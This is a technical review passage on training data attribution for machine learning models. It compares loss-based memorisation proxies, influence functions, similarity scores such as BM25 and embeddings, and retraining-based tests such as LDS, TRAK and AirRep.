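The model memorised only the rare example. Final loss does not distinguish it from the typical one. Average loss does, but it ranks the random example first, although the model learned nothing from it. Only a comparison with a model that was not trained on these examples identifies the rare one.

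*Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) proposes cumulative sample loss, the loss an example accumulates over training, as a proxy for memorisation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes it as an average of the losses recorded at the end of each epoch (a full pass over the training data). Ravikumar and colleagues derive a theoretical link between this loss, the time a model takes to learn an example, and memorisation. They report that the proxy closely resembles the retraining score, takes four orders of magnitude less computation, and achieves state-of-the-art results in detecting mislabelled and duplicate examples.

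The reasoning behind this proxy is that a model learns an example early if other examples help, and late if it has to memorise the example. Other measures of learning speed support this to some extent. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found a moderate correlation between an example's memorisation score and the training step after which the model's prediction for it stays correct. In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024), examples on which the model was more confident during training tended to have lower memorisation scores. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* applies the same idea to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, also accumulated over training.

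The random example in the table is less of a problem for an image classifier that eventually fits every training example. It would memorise the random label too, so a high average loss would correctly indicate memorisation. A language model may see a random serial number once and never learn it, so its loss on that text stays high without any memorisation. The agreement between cumulative loss and memorisation in image classifiers may therefore not carry over to pretraining.

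Comparing the loss with that of models that never saw the example is more reliable, but training those models uses most of the compute that the method was meant to save. Membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an example was in a model's training data, face the same problem. *The Tail Tells All* (2025) explains that a low loss can come from either memorisation or generalisation, and that the most effective attacks train tens to hundreds of reference models, probably to separate the two. Each reference model takes as much compute to train as the original. Held-out data doesn't avoid the problem either, as *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that validation loss alone could not reveal memorisation in diffusion models that generate images.

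### Choosing which examples to keep

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used errors early in training to decide which images a classifier needs. Their EL2N score is the length of the residual, averaged over ten separately trained networks. They computed it a few epochs into training, removed the images with the lowest scores, and trained new networks on the rest. Networks trained on the remaining half of CIFAR-10 had slightly better test accuracy than those trained on the full set. On CIFAR-100, removing a quarter of the images lowered accuracy by at most about 1%.

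Leaving an example out of one training step changes how fast any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a very short gradient therefore can't have much effect at that step. An example with a long gradient may also have little effect, because its gradient may be irrelevant to the other example or cancel against other gradients. This supports discarding examples with small errors, but it doesn't show that examples with large errors are useful.

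Accuracy fell sharply when Paul and colleagues kept only a small fraction of the images with the highest scores. They suggest that such a set leaves out whole groups of ordinary images that appear in the test data. Removing a small number of the very highest-scoring images improved accuracy, especially when the training data contained wrong labels. Scores from one network also worked less well than scores averaged over several, so the loss that a single training run records without extra computation is a weaker signal than the one they tested.

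*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* also claimed that gradient length could identify important examples before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed the paper's overall results but not this claim. A bug in the software library Flax caused the discrepancy, and Paul and colleagues have corrected their paper.

Pruning experiments measure average accuracy over a test set, which can hide effects on individual predictions. Removing a training image from one of Feldman and Zhang's pairs would hardly change ImageNet accuracy, even if the prediction for one test image depended heavily on it.

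Reducible loss is meant to screen out examples that have a high loss but contain nothing useful to learn. It is the current model's loss on an example minus the loss of a reference model trained on other data. If the example is random, both losses are high and the difference is near zero. If the reference model predicts the example well but the current model does not, the difference is large and the example is probably worth training on. At the first checkpoint in the table above, with the unseen model as the reference, reducible loss is about 0.21 for the typical example and zero for both the random and the rare examples. A selection rule based on reducible loss would therefore skip the rare example, which the model would have to memorise.

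For language models, the usual loss-based score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A filter might remove text with very high perplexity because it looks garbled, or text with very low perplexity because the model has little left to learn from it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, compared perplexity with a gradient-based score that doesn't depend on a query. This score, which they call an example's contribution, measures how much a training step on the example moves the parameters towards their final values in the same run.

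If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters and $d$ is the vector from the current parameters to the final ones, the contribution of a single step is

$$2\,\Delta \cdot d - \|\Delta\|^2$$

The second term is a penalty for large steps. Suppose the final parameters are at a distance of 1. A step of 0.5 straight towards them contributes 0.75, a step of 2 overshoots and contributes 0, and a step of 3 contributes −3. A large gradient norm therefore increases the penalty, although the same squared norm, apart from the step size, makes TracIn's self-influence high. In practice, Nishida and colleagues worked from saved checkpoints and replaced the penalty with the dot product of the example's step and the total movement between two checkpoints. The norm of an individual gradient affects that version less directly.

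They applied it to Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. They sampled 1,000 of the sequences that the model had trained on between each pair of consecutive checkpoints and sorted them by perplexity into five equal groups. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the groups contributed roughly equally early in training and again late in training. In the middle, the highest-perplexity group's share of the contribution rose from about 20% to 25%, and the lowest-perplexity group's share fell to about 15%. Perplexity was therefore only weakly related to contribution, and only in the middle of training.

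A filter that always removed the highest-perplexity text would have discarded sequences that contributed more than average in mid-training. That doesn't prove the filter would have made the model worse, because Nishida and colleagues did not retrain without those sequences. The measure also takes the final parameters as its target, and the high-perplexity text helped determine those parameters.

To check the checkpoint approximation, they repeated parts of training for a 70-million-parameter model and saved every step. The approximation's rank correlation with the exact contribution was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. Literature tended to contribute more early on, while science and technology text contributed more later. This shift did not consistently appear when they scored examples with a TracIn-style measure against the loss on particular subjects. How much an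 example helps the whole run can differ from how much it helps with one subject, so a single score per example can't measure both.

### High-loss examples at the top of influence rankings

High-loss examples can dominate influence rankings for many unrelated queries, as they did in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' BERT classifiers. For each of two image classifiers, *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) used influence functions to find the training image with the highest positive influence on each of 10,000 test images. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, only 2,279 different training images ranked first for any test image, and the network gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.43. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, there were 2,704 such images, with an average probability of 0.17.

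Their alternative, RelatIF, divides an example's influence on the query by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version divides by the square root of self-influence. On CIFAR-10, this increased the number of different top examples to 8,336 and their average probability to 0.93. In another test, a model classified surnames by language, and the query was the Russian name "Vasyukov". The top examples from influence functions were Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as "Bakai" and "Jugai". RelatIF returned Russian names ending in "kov".

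The original influence estimates aren't necessarily wrong just because the training examples RelatIF picks look like better explanations. Barshan and colleagues checked this by retraining the digit classifier. For each of 100 test images, they removed the training image ranked highest by one score and retrained with the same random seed. They then measured the change in loss on the test image and the overall change in loss across the training set, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes.

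| How they chose the removed image | Change in loss on the test image | Overall change across the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, dividing by the root of self-influence | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The high-loss examples did affect the queries, at least in this simple model, but they also affected nearly everything else. RelatIF's choices had about 80% as much effect on the query, a difference within experimental error, and less than a tenth of the overall effect. The nearest training image had less than half the effect of the influence function's choice.

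Other researchers have adjusted their rankings because of the same problem. Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists because they had strong scores for many different queries. The 2023 study of offensive comments used the cosine of the gradients instead of their dot product for the same reason. If a match between training loss and influence disappears after this kind of normalisation, loss has mainly identified examples with broad effects and does little to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

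### Linking loss to a query

One can make training loss specific to a query by updating the model slightly on that query and measuring which training examples' losses change. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose that a training example's effect on a query correlates with how much training on the query changes that example's loss. Their method, Forward-INF, has four steps.

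1. Compute the loss of every training example under the trained model.
2. Take a few gradient steps on the query.
3. Compute every training example's loss again under the changed model.
4. Rank the examples by the difference between the two losses.

By default, the second step uses gradient ascent, which raises the query's loss. A model that already predicts the query well has a small gradient on it, so an ordinary training step, which lowers the loss, would change little. The examples whose losses rise most with the query's loss count as the most helpful. Ko and colleagues found that ascent and descent worked about equally well.

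An ascent step of size $\alpha$ on the query changes the loss on training example $j$ by about $\alpha\, g_i \cdot g_j$. Gradient similarity relies on the same approximation, with the two examples swapped. With one small step, the method gives the same ranking as gradient similarity without computing a gradient for any training example. It captures the residual agreement that plain loss and embedding similarity miss, and it includes every layer but not the inverse Hessian. With larger or repeated steps, the approximation becomes inaccurate and the ranking can differ from gradient similarity.

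How much compute Forward-INF saves depends on the number of queries. In one of Ko and colleagues' measurements on an image model, computing gradients took up to 10.9 times as long as a forward pass and used 5.4 times as much memory. Forward-INF replaces the training gradients with forward passes and can reuse the losses from the first step, but every new query needs another forward pass over all the training data. A method that stores compressed gradients computes them once and then compares them with each query using little compute. If computing a gradient takes between 3 and 11 times as long as a forward pass, storing gradients becomes faster overall after roughly two to ten queries.

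Ko and colleagues first tested the hypothesis by retraining models. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 images, the two directions of influence had a correlation of 0.97 and a rank correlation of 0.81. For a convolutional network, individual effects were too noisy to measure, so they compared 30 groups of training images in which the share of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 100%, and found a rank correlation of 0.88. This is encouraging, but the groups were designed to differ greatly in quality, and distinguishing among thousands of correctly labelled examples is harder.

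Ko and colleagues also used 20 training images as queries and checked whether each method ranked the image itself first. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF did so every time and took 0.3 minutes per query. The best setting for influence functions succeeded 45% of the time and took 15 minutes per query, while TracIn never exceeded 6%. They attribute TracIn's failure to other training images having larger gradients in a similar direction, which lets those images outrank an exact copy.

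This test favours Forward-INF, however. Its ascent steps raise the query's loss, and an exact copy always has the same loss as the query. The copy should therefore rank near the top unless some other example's loss rises even more. Ko and colleagues also suggest using such copies to choose the number of steps and the step size. A method could pass this test and still rank the remaining examples badly.

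Ko and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on chosen photographs, then used new images it generated as queries instead of exact copies of the photographs. In all 20 cases, Forward-INF ranked a fine-tuning photograph first among up to 20,000 candidates. These photographs were probably easier to find than an ordinary pretraining image because the fine-tuning was recent and concentrated on a few images.

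The gains were smaller for language. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, and searched 15,000 candidate texts for those that stated the fact in a query. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct text comes first, 0.5 if the first correct text comes second, and so on, averaged over queries. Forward-INF scored 0.210 and TracIn 0.166. Forward-INF was also more than four times as fast, but both methods had a fixed time budget, so TracIn scored lower partly because it could not examine every candidate in time. With paraphrased texts, Forward-INF scored 0.203 and TracIn 0.187, and their precision was almost identical, at 0.1551 and 0.1549.

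## Do similarity and influence rank the same examples highly?

Unlike training loss, similarity scores rank the training data separately for each query, so researchers can compare that ranking with an influence ranking. Two 2026 studies made this comparison for language models and gave different advice. Anders and colleagues suggest filtering by similarity first and then using influence, while Schoenegger and Roth advise against filtering with one family of methods and scoring with another.

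### An early comparison on classifiers

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared similarity with gradient-based influence in 2021, using BERT classifiers for sentiment and for whether one sentence follows from another. They scored 500 training examples against each of 100 test examples and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Hidden-state similarity correlated only modestly with the gradient-based scores, and similarity from an external encoder hardly correlated with them.

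The gradient-based scores agreed much better with each other. Influence functions computed on only the last layer ranked examples in nearly the same order as those computed on the top five layers, and took less than 0.01 seconds per query instead of about five minutes.

Dividing by vector length, as cosine similarity does, mattered more in some tests than the choice between gradients and hidden states. In one test, each training example served as its own query, so a good score should rank that example first. On the sentiment data, the cosine of hidden states ranked it first every time, and the cosine of gradients did so 95.9% of the time. The rate was only 0.73% for the dot product of hidden states and 0.01% for influence functions, because a few examples with very large gradients came first for every query.

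Another test looked for a known shortcut, where a model judges that one sentence follows from another just because they share many words. For queries on which the model made this mistake, the top training example had an average word overlap of 0.56 under hidden-state cosine and 0.55 under gradient cosine. The average was 0.43 under influence functions, close to the 0.40 for random examples. Two scores can therefore rank the same kind of training example highest even if their full rankings correlate only modestly.

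### BM25 against EK-FAC

Anders and colleagues compared word matching with influence functions on six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. With help from Google's Gemini model, they wrote 100 short prompts, such as "The capital city of France is", and had each of the six models complete them. Each prompt and its completion formed a query. For each query, they ranked 100,000 documents once by BM25 and once by the absolute value of the EK-FAC influence estimate.

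The documents were a random sample from DCLM, an open collection of web text, cut to 300 tokens each. The study used the same sample for all six models. The developers of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 have not published their training data, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether these models trained on the documents. For these models, an influence estimate describes roughly how training on a document would affect the response. It does not show that the response came from that document. The study's main figures come from OLMo2-1B, whose training data is open, though the version used had been instruction-tuned after pretraining.

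Spearman's correlation gives every part of the ranking a say, and with 100,000 documents the irrelevant ones swamp the few that matter. Anders and colleagues therefore used agreement at depth $d$, the share of documents that two top-$d$ lists have in common:

$$A_d = \frac{|T_d^{\text{BM25}} \cap T_d^{\text{influence}}|}{d}$$

Here $T_d$ is the set of the $d$ highest-ranked documents. Two unrelated rankings of $N$ documents agree on an expected fraction $d/N$ of their top $d$, which is 0.1% for the top 100 of 100,000. The two lists can also differ in length, for example when measuring how much of BM25's top 100 is in the top 1,000 by influence. For OLMo2-1B, the averages over the 100 queries were as follows.

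| Comparison | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| BM25's top 100 and influence's top 100 | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 within influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 within BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 within influence's top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
| Influence's top 100 within BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

Anders and colleagues conclude that the influence and BM25 rankings "agree significantly". The agreement is far above chance, but on average only 11 of the 100 most influential documents are in BM25's top 100, and about 35 fall outside the top fifth of its ranking.

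Documents that share many words with the query tend to have fairly high influence, but many influential documents share few words with it. The other five models showed the same asymmetry near the top of the ranking, although for Gemma 3 it disappeared beyond about rank 5,000. This may be because some documents have large gradients and affect many queries at once, which BM25 cannot detect.

Agreement varies widely between queries, which the averages don't show. For "Renewable energy sources include", the top three documents were very similar under both scores. For "If you look closely, you will notice", which has no particular topic, the two lists had nothing visibly in common. For a query about opening a locked door, the document BM25 ranked third was about Scrum, a method for managing software projects, and influence ranked it 9,772nd. In Sindlinger and colleagues' removal tests, results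 also depended on the query. BM25 recovered every removed sentence for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" but did worse than the best influence method for most other phenomena.

When Anders and colleagues dropped the Hessian from their influence estimate and ranked by plain gradient similarity, agreement with embedding similarity in the top 100 fell from 11% to 1%. They take this to suggest that better influence estimates agree more with embedding similarity. This assumes that EK-FAC, the estimate that includes the Hessian, is the better one here, which they did not check by retraining.

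The rise from 1% to 11% could also come partly from a feature that BM25 and EK-FAC share, whether or not EK-FAC predicts the results of retraining better. Both discount what most training documents have in common, which is words for BM25 and gradient directions for the inverse Hessian in EK-FAC. Without that discount, documents with large gradients in common directions probably fill the top of the list for every query. Both explanations may be true, and a ranking comparison can't separate them.

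### Filtering by similarity, then refining by influence

The partial agreement suggests a pipeline that would avoid most of the gradient computation:

1. Score every training document against the query with BM25.
2. Keep the highest-scoring documents, say 1%.
3. Compute influence estimates for those documents only, and rank them by influence.

The refining step can remove irrelevant documents, such as the one about Scrum, but it can't bring back anything that the filter discarded. The number of influential documents that remain after step 2 therefore matters most.

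Anders and colleagues tested whether BM25 and influence rank the same documents highly, using two AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They first mixed BM25's top 100 documents for each query with 100 random documents, and influence scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. They then mixed the 100 documents with the highest influence scores with 100 random documents, and BM25 scores separated those groups with an AUC of 0.63.

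The first result, 0.83, shows only that documents BM25 selects are usually more influential than random ones, although they describe it as support for filtering with BM25. The 0.63 indicates how well the filter would keep influential documents, and it is poor. A document from the top 100 by influence scores higher on BM25 than a random document only 63% of the time.

That figure may be somewhat too pessimistic, because Anders and colleagues pooled the scores of all queries. A random document can have a higher BM25 score against a long query than a well-matched document has against a short one. Joining the overlaps in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.75 within a typical query. The overlaps are easier to interpret than the AUC. A filter that keeps 1% of the documents loses 72% of the 100 documents ranked highest by influence, and one that keeps 20% loses about 35%.

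An older pipeline, *FastIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020), lost a similar share of the most influential examples using a different kind of similarity. It filtered a BERT classifier's training data by distance between final-layer hidden states, then computed influence functions for the nearest neighbours. Keeping 50,000 of the roughly 390,000 examples retained close to 60% of the most influential ones, and keeping 5,000 retained 20%.

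Their full method cut the time per query from over two hours to about 90 seconds, partly by using a faster Hessian estimate and four graphics processors. That version kept only 1,000 neighbours, so it can't have retained more of the influential examples than the 20% they measured with 5,000 neighbours.

Whether it is acceptable to miss influential documents depends on the purpose. A tool that shows users some training documents related to a response can miss most of the influential ones, as long as those it shows are relevant. An investigation into why a model behaves in some way needs to find more of them, especially if the cause might share few words with the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues, who used a word-overlap filter for some of their queries, point out that when two queries appear to have different influential documents, the difference may be real or may only reflect which documents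 the filter let through.

The reason to use a filter is to save compute. Anders and colleagues estimate that scoring 1 billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 Nvidia H200 processors. But their own runs took an hour per prompt, which scales up to about 2,000 days. Processing many prompts in one pass over the data would reduce this a lot. Without that saving, a filter that kept 1% of the documents for each prompt would cut the time to about 20 days.

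Better gradient compression reduces the need for a filter on smaller corpora. *LoRIF* (Salzmann, 2026) stores each compressed gradient as a pair of thin matrices and reports up to 20 times less storage and faster queries than an earlier compression method, with attribution quality at least as good. The experiments cover models of up to 70 billion parameters but no more than 3.8 million training examples, which is enough for many fine-tuning datasets but far fewer than a pretraining corpus contains.

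Another option is to train the filter on influence scores. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a language model's gradient-based rankings, so scoring a new document takes only one pass through the encoder. Unlike an ordinary embedding, this encoder could in principle learn to separate helpful from harmful examples with similar wording.

### Twelve scores on the same data

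Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 scores from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, external embeddings and lexical scores. The gradient family contained raw gradients, normalised gradients, gradients rescaled as the Adam training algorithm would rescale them, and a Hessian-corrected version. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets covering general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. For each of the 35 resulting models, they compared the scores on 1,000 random training documents, using three kinds of measure.

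Representational alignment doesn't involve a query. For each method, they compare every document with every other one, which gives a table of 1,000 by 1,000 similarities. If $K_a$ and $K_b$ are these tables for methods $a$ and $b$, after centring, their main measure is the cosine between the tables:

$$\text{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{\langle K_a, K_b\rangle}{\|K_a\|\,\|K_b\|}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is high when two methods group the documents the same way. Its numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

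Functional alignment measures how closely two methods' document rankings agree for each query, using Spearman's correlation and two alternatives, and averages the results over queries. The first alternative, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of document pairs that the two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The second, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to agreement at the top of the rankings.

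They introduce a measure called cross-method predictability. For each query, they draw 2,000 random pairs of documents and fit a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs. The regression predicts which document method $b$ ranks higher, using only the difference between the two documents' scores under method $a$. Cross-method predictability is the regression's accuracy on the remaining pairs.

Alignment between families of methods was low on all three, with few exceptions. Schoenegger and Roth call the rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores "negligible", lower than in the 2021 BERT study. Predictability was consistently above 0.75 only within a family. Between families, only lexical scores and external embeddings exceeded 0.65. They conclude that a low-compute filter for a compute-heavy method should come from the same family.

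The predictability figures need some care, because the regression fits a separate weight for every query. If method $b$ ranks the documents in exactly the reverse order of method $a$, the weight comes out negative and the accuracy is perfect. With a single input and no intercept, the accuracy for a query is approximately

$$\frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

The accuracy measure contains nearly the same information as Kendall's $\tau$ with the sign removed, so an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.65 to about 0.3 or −0.3. Schoenegger and Roth interpret the measure as local agreement on pairs of documents rather than agreement on the whole ranking, but the pairs come from the whole ranking, and $\tau$ is computed from the same kind of pairs.

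Schoenegger and Roth report that gradient similarity and the Hessian-corrected score have high predictability and high representational alignment, but negligible rank correlation. This could happen if the two rankings match on some queries and are reversed on others, so that the positive and negative correlations cancel in the average. A person filtering with gradient similarity would then need to know which queries' rankings to reverse, and fitting the regression to find out requires the compute-intensive Hessian-corrected scores.

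If a near-zero rank correlation rules out embeddings as a proxy for influence functions, it should also count against plain gradient similarity. Their data also contain an exception to the advice to stay within a family. On the general instruction dataset, predictability between Adam-adjusted gradients and the Hessian-corrected score was only 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Schoenegger and Roth also read the five nearest neighbours of selected documents under four of the scores. BM25 often matched documents on repeated prompt templates, such as the invented personas in the mathematics and code data. Gradients and embeddings more often grouped documents by the kind of response, such as refusals. For one coding task, chosen because the overlap was especially high, gradients and an external embedding shared four of five neighbours. So gradients and embeddings sometimes agree on the closest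 examples, even though their rankings of all 1,000 documents are nearly unrelated on average.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies compared different pairs of scores. Anders and colleagues left out embeddings, while Schoenegger and Roth stress the negligible correlation between gradients and embeddings. The studies also use BM25 differently. Anders and colleagues score each document directly against the query. Schoenegger and Roth represent each text by its BM25 scores against all the training documents, then compare two texts by taking the dot product of their score vectors. This makes two texts similar if they share words with the same other documents, so repeated templates may count for even more than usual.

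The studies also looked at different parts of the ranking. If two rankings of 100,000 documents had the same top 100 and ordered everything else independently, their Spearman correlation would be only about 0.003. An 11% overlap at the top can therefore occur with a rank correlation near zero. This can't be the full explanation, because Schoenegger and Roth also found weak agreement between families on rank-biased overlap, which emphasises the top. But their top was much less selective. The top 0.1% is 100 documents in a set of 100,000, but only one in a sample of 1,000. A random sample of that size from a varied dataset may contain hardly anything related to a given query, and the order of unrelated documents means little under any score.

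Anders and colleagues ranked examples by absolute influence, while Schoenegger and Roth ranked them from most helpful to most harmful. Suppose four documents have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to the query, and influences of +4, −5, −1 and +0.5. The Spearman correlation between similarity and absolute influence is 0.8. With signed influence, it drops to 0.2, because the second document is very similar to the query and also the most harmful. Ranking by absolute influence therefore favours similarity scores. It is the appropriate test for finding every document that affected a response, but not for finding which documents made the model more likely to give it.

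The gradients also came from different parameters. Anders and colleagues took gradients for the models' own weights. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains small added matrices, in this case only in the attention layers. Their gradients therefore omit the output layer, where final-layer hidden-state similarity is an exact factor of gradient similarity. This omission probably lowers the correlation between gradient similarity and hidden-state similarity, although the 2021 study found only a modest correlation for BERT classifiers even with last-layer gradients.

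The two studies also correct for curvature differently. Schoenegger and Roth replaced EK-FAC with a shortcut that inverts a very simple matrix for each training example and averages the results, which can discount common directions much less strongly. The overlap with BM25 in the other study depended heavily on the curvature correction, so a weaker correction could by itself explain part of the lower agreement.

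Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. Schoenegger and Roth's gradient scores already exist for all 35 models, so ranking the scores by absolute size and comparing them with ordinary BM25 would test two of the explanations without computing new gradients.

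## Tests against retraining

When similarity and influence disagree about which documents matter, retraining can show which is right. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS).

### How the score works

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compute the LDS in four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its output on the query, such as the loss or the probability of the correct answer.
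3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs.

In symbols, for query $i$, subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ and attribution scores $\tau_{ij}$,

$$\text{LDS}(i) = \rho\Big(\{f_i(\theta_{S_k})\}_{k=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{j \in S_k} \tau_{ij}\Big\}_{k=1}^{m}\Big)$$

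where $f_i(\theta_{S_k})$ is the output on the query after training on $S_k$. The usual figure is an average over many queries.

The four examples from the Canberra illustration can serve as a tiny training set. Example 1 is the near copy of the query, 2 is the version that ends in Sydney, 3 is the related sentence and 4 is the unrelated one. They form six pairs. The values given below as measured probabilities are invented, and the last two columns give each pair's summed gradient similarities and summed cosines from the earlier table.

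| Subset | Measured probability of "Canberra" | Sum of gradient similarities | Sum of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.485 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | −0.215 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.20 | −0.44 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.5 |

Gradient similarity puts only one pair of subsets in the wrong order and gets an LDS of 0.94. Cosine similarity gets 0.26, partly because it predicts the best result for the subset containing examples 1 and 2, one of which teaches the wrong answer.

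Since all subsets have the same size, adding a constant to every example's score doesn't change the test result. A similarity score can therefore do well even if it is never negative. It does badly when it ranks harmful examples above helpful ones or puts helpful examples in the wrong order.

### Generic embeddings against gradients

In 2023, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets containing half the training data. They tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. They concluded that neither hidden-state similarity nor the influence functions available at the time could meaningfully predict how the models' outputs would change. Because influence functions use gradients, these results counted against embeddings without favouring gradient-based methods in general.

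Their own method, TRAK, did much better. It compresses gradients by random projection and scores a training example by

$$\phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_j \,(1 - p_j)$$

Here $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the compressed gradients of the log-odds of the correct answer for the query and the training example. $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives example $j$'s correct answer. The inverse matrix corrects for curvature, and $1 - p_j$ is the example's error. TRAK averages these quantities over several models trained on random subsets, then sets small scores to zero.

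On average, TRAK predicted the results of retraining about as well as datamodels, which fit a regression directly to those results, with less than a hundredth of the computation. In the cases that Park and colleagues display, TRAK's top examples resemble the queries, and most of the helpful ones have the same class as the query. Influential examples therefore often resemble the query, but resemblance isn't enough to identify them.

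More recently, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets. The table gives the LDS of three generic similarity scores, two gradient-based methods, and AirRep, the encoder they trained for attribution. TF-IDF is a word-matching score that, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words. LoGra is an influence function on compressed gradients.

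| Score | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, last layer | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| GTE-Small (external embedding) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| TF-IDF | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| TracIn | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| LoGra, 18,432 numbers per example | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

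On three of the datasets, the two generic embeddings predicted almost nothing, and simple word matching did better. But on SafeRLHF, GTE-Small equalled the best gradient-based method while storing 384 numbers per example. The average of 0.08 does not show this difference between datasets.

SafeRLHF responses are labelled safe or unsafe, and a general text encoder already distinguishes the two well. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same label as the query. On SafeRLHF, the labels matched 90.6% of the time with GTE-Small and 83.2% with LoGra. On FLAN, where the label is one of 66 language tasks, they matched 50.6% of the time with GTE-Small and 85.4% with LoGra.

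A generic embedding may therefore work when it already captures the distinction that drives the model's behaviour. However, two methods can identify the source of examples equally often and still differ in LDS. GTE-Small matched a smaller version of LoGra at identifying the source of Tulu examples, but its LDS was 0.01, compared with 0.10 for that version of LoGra.

### Training an embedding to predict influence

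An influence function can itself be written as an embedding similarity. When $H$ is symmetric and has positive curvature in every direction, as the usual approximations ensure,

$$g_i^\top H^{-1} g_j = (H^{-1/2} g_i) \cdot (H^{-1/2} g_j)$$

LoGra stores a compressed version of these vectors, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two stored vectors can therefore represent influence, including negative influence. It is hard to get suitable vectors without computing gradients for every example.

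AirRep learns them from the results of retraining. Sun and colleagues produced the training signal as follows.

1. They sampled 100,000 training texts and 10,000 held-out texts from a large dataset.
2. They drew 100 subsets of 1,000 training texts and fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model on each.
3. They measured the loss of each resulting model on every held-out text.
4. They repeated this 100 times, for 10,000 fine-tuned models in total.

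The encoder is initialized from GTE-Small, which has 30 million parameters. The training objective compares two subsets at a time and trains the encoder to give a higher score to the subset that produced the lower loss on a given text. Pairs with nearly equal losses get no weight, since the difference may be noise.

AirRep also replaces the plain sum over a subset with a weighted one:

$$f(i, S) = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j \,(e_i \cdot e_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp|e_i \cdot e_j|}{\sum_{k \in S} \exp|e_i \cdot e_k|}$$

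The vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the embeddings of the query and the training example. Examples with a strong positive or negative score get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1.

Without this weighting, training the encoder raised the average LDS from 0.08 to 0.20, slightly above LoGra's 0.18. Combining training with the weighting raised it to 0.26, but adding the weighting to the untrained encoder or to LoGra helped very little. The vectors had 384 numbers both before and after training, so GTE-Small's low score comes from what its vectors encode, not from their format.

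AirRep had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike LoGra, it was trained on results from the same kind of retraining experiment as the test, on the same model. Sun and colleagues did keep the evaluation data out of its training. The encoder probably learned, in part, to recognise the kind of task. Its accuracy at matching FLAN tasks rose from 50.6% to 86.4%, although it was not trained on task labels.

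The method requires heavy computation before the first query. The full procedure fine-tunes 10,000 models and measures about 100 million losses. A smaller version, trained on about 100,000 examples, matches LoGra with 1,152 numbers per example. Including training, this version takes as long as LoGra to score about 475,000 examples, which is 5.6 hours on one A100 processor. In 24 hours it can score over 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGra. The 475,000-example figure doesn't apply to the encoder with an LDS of 0.26, which needed far more training data.

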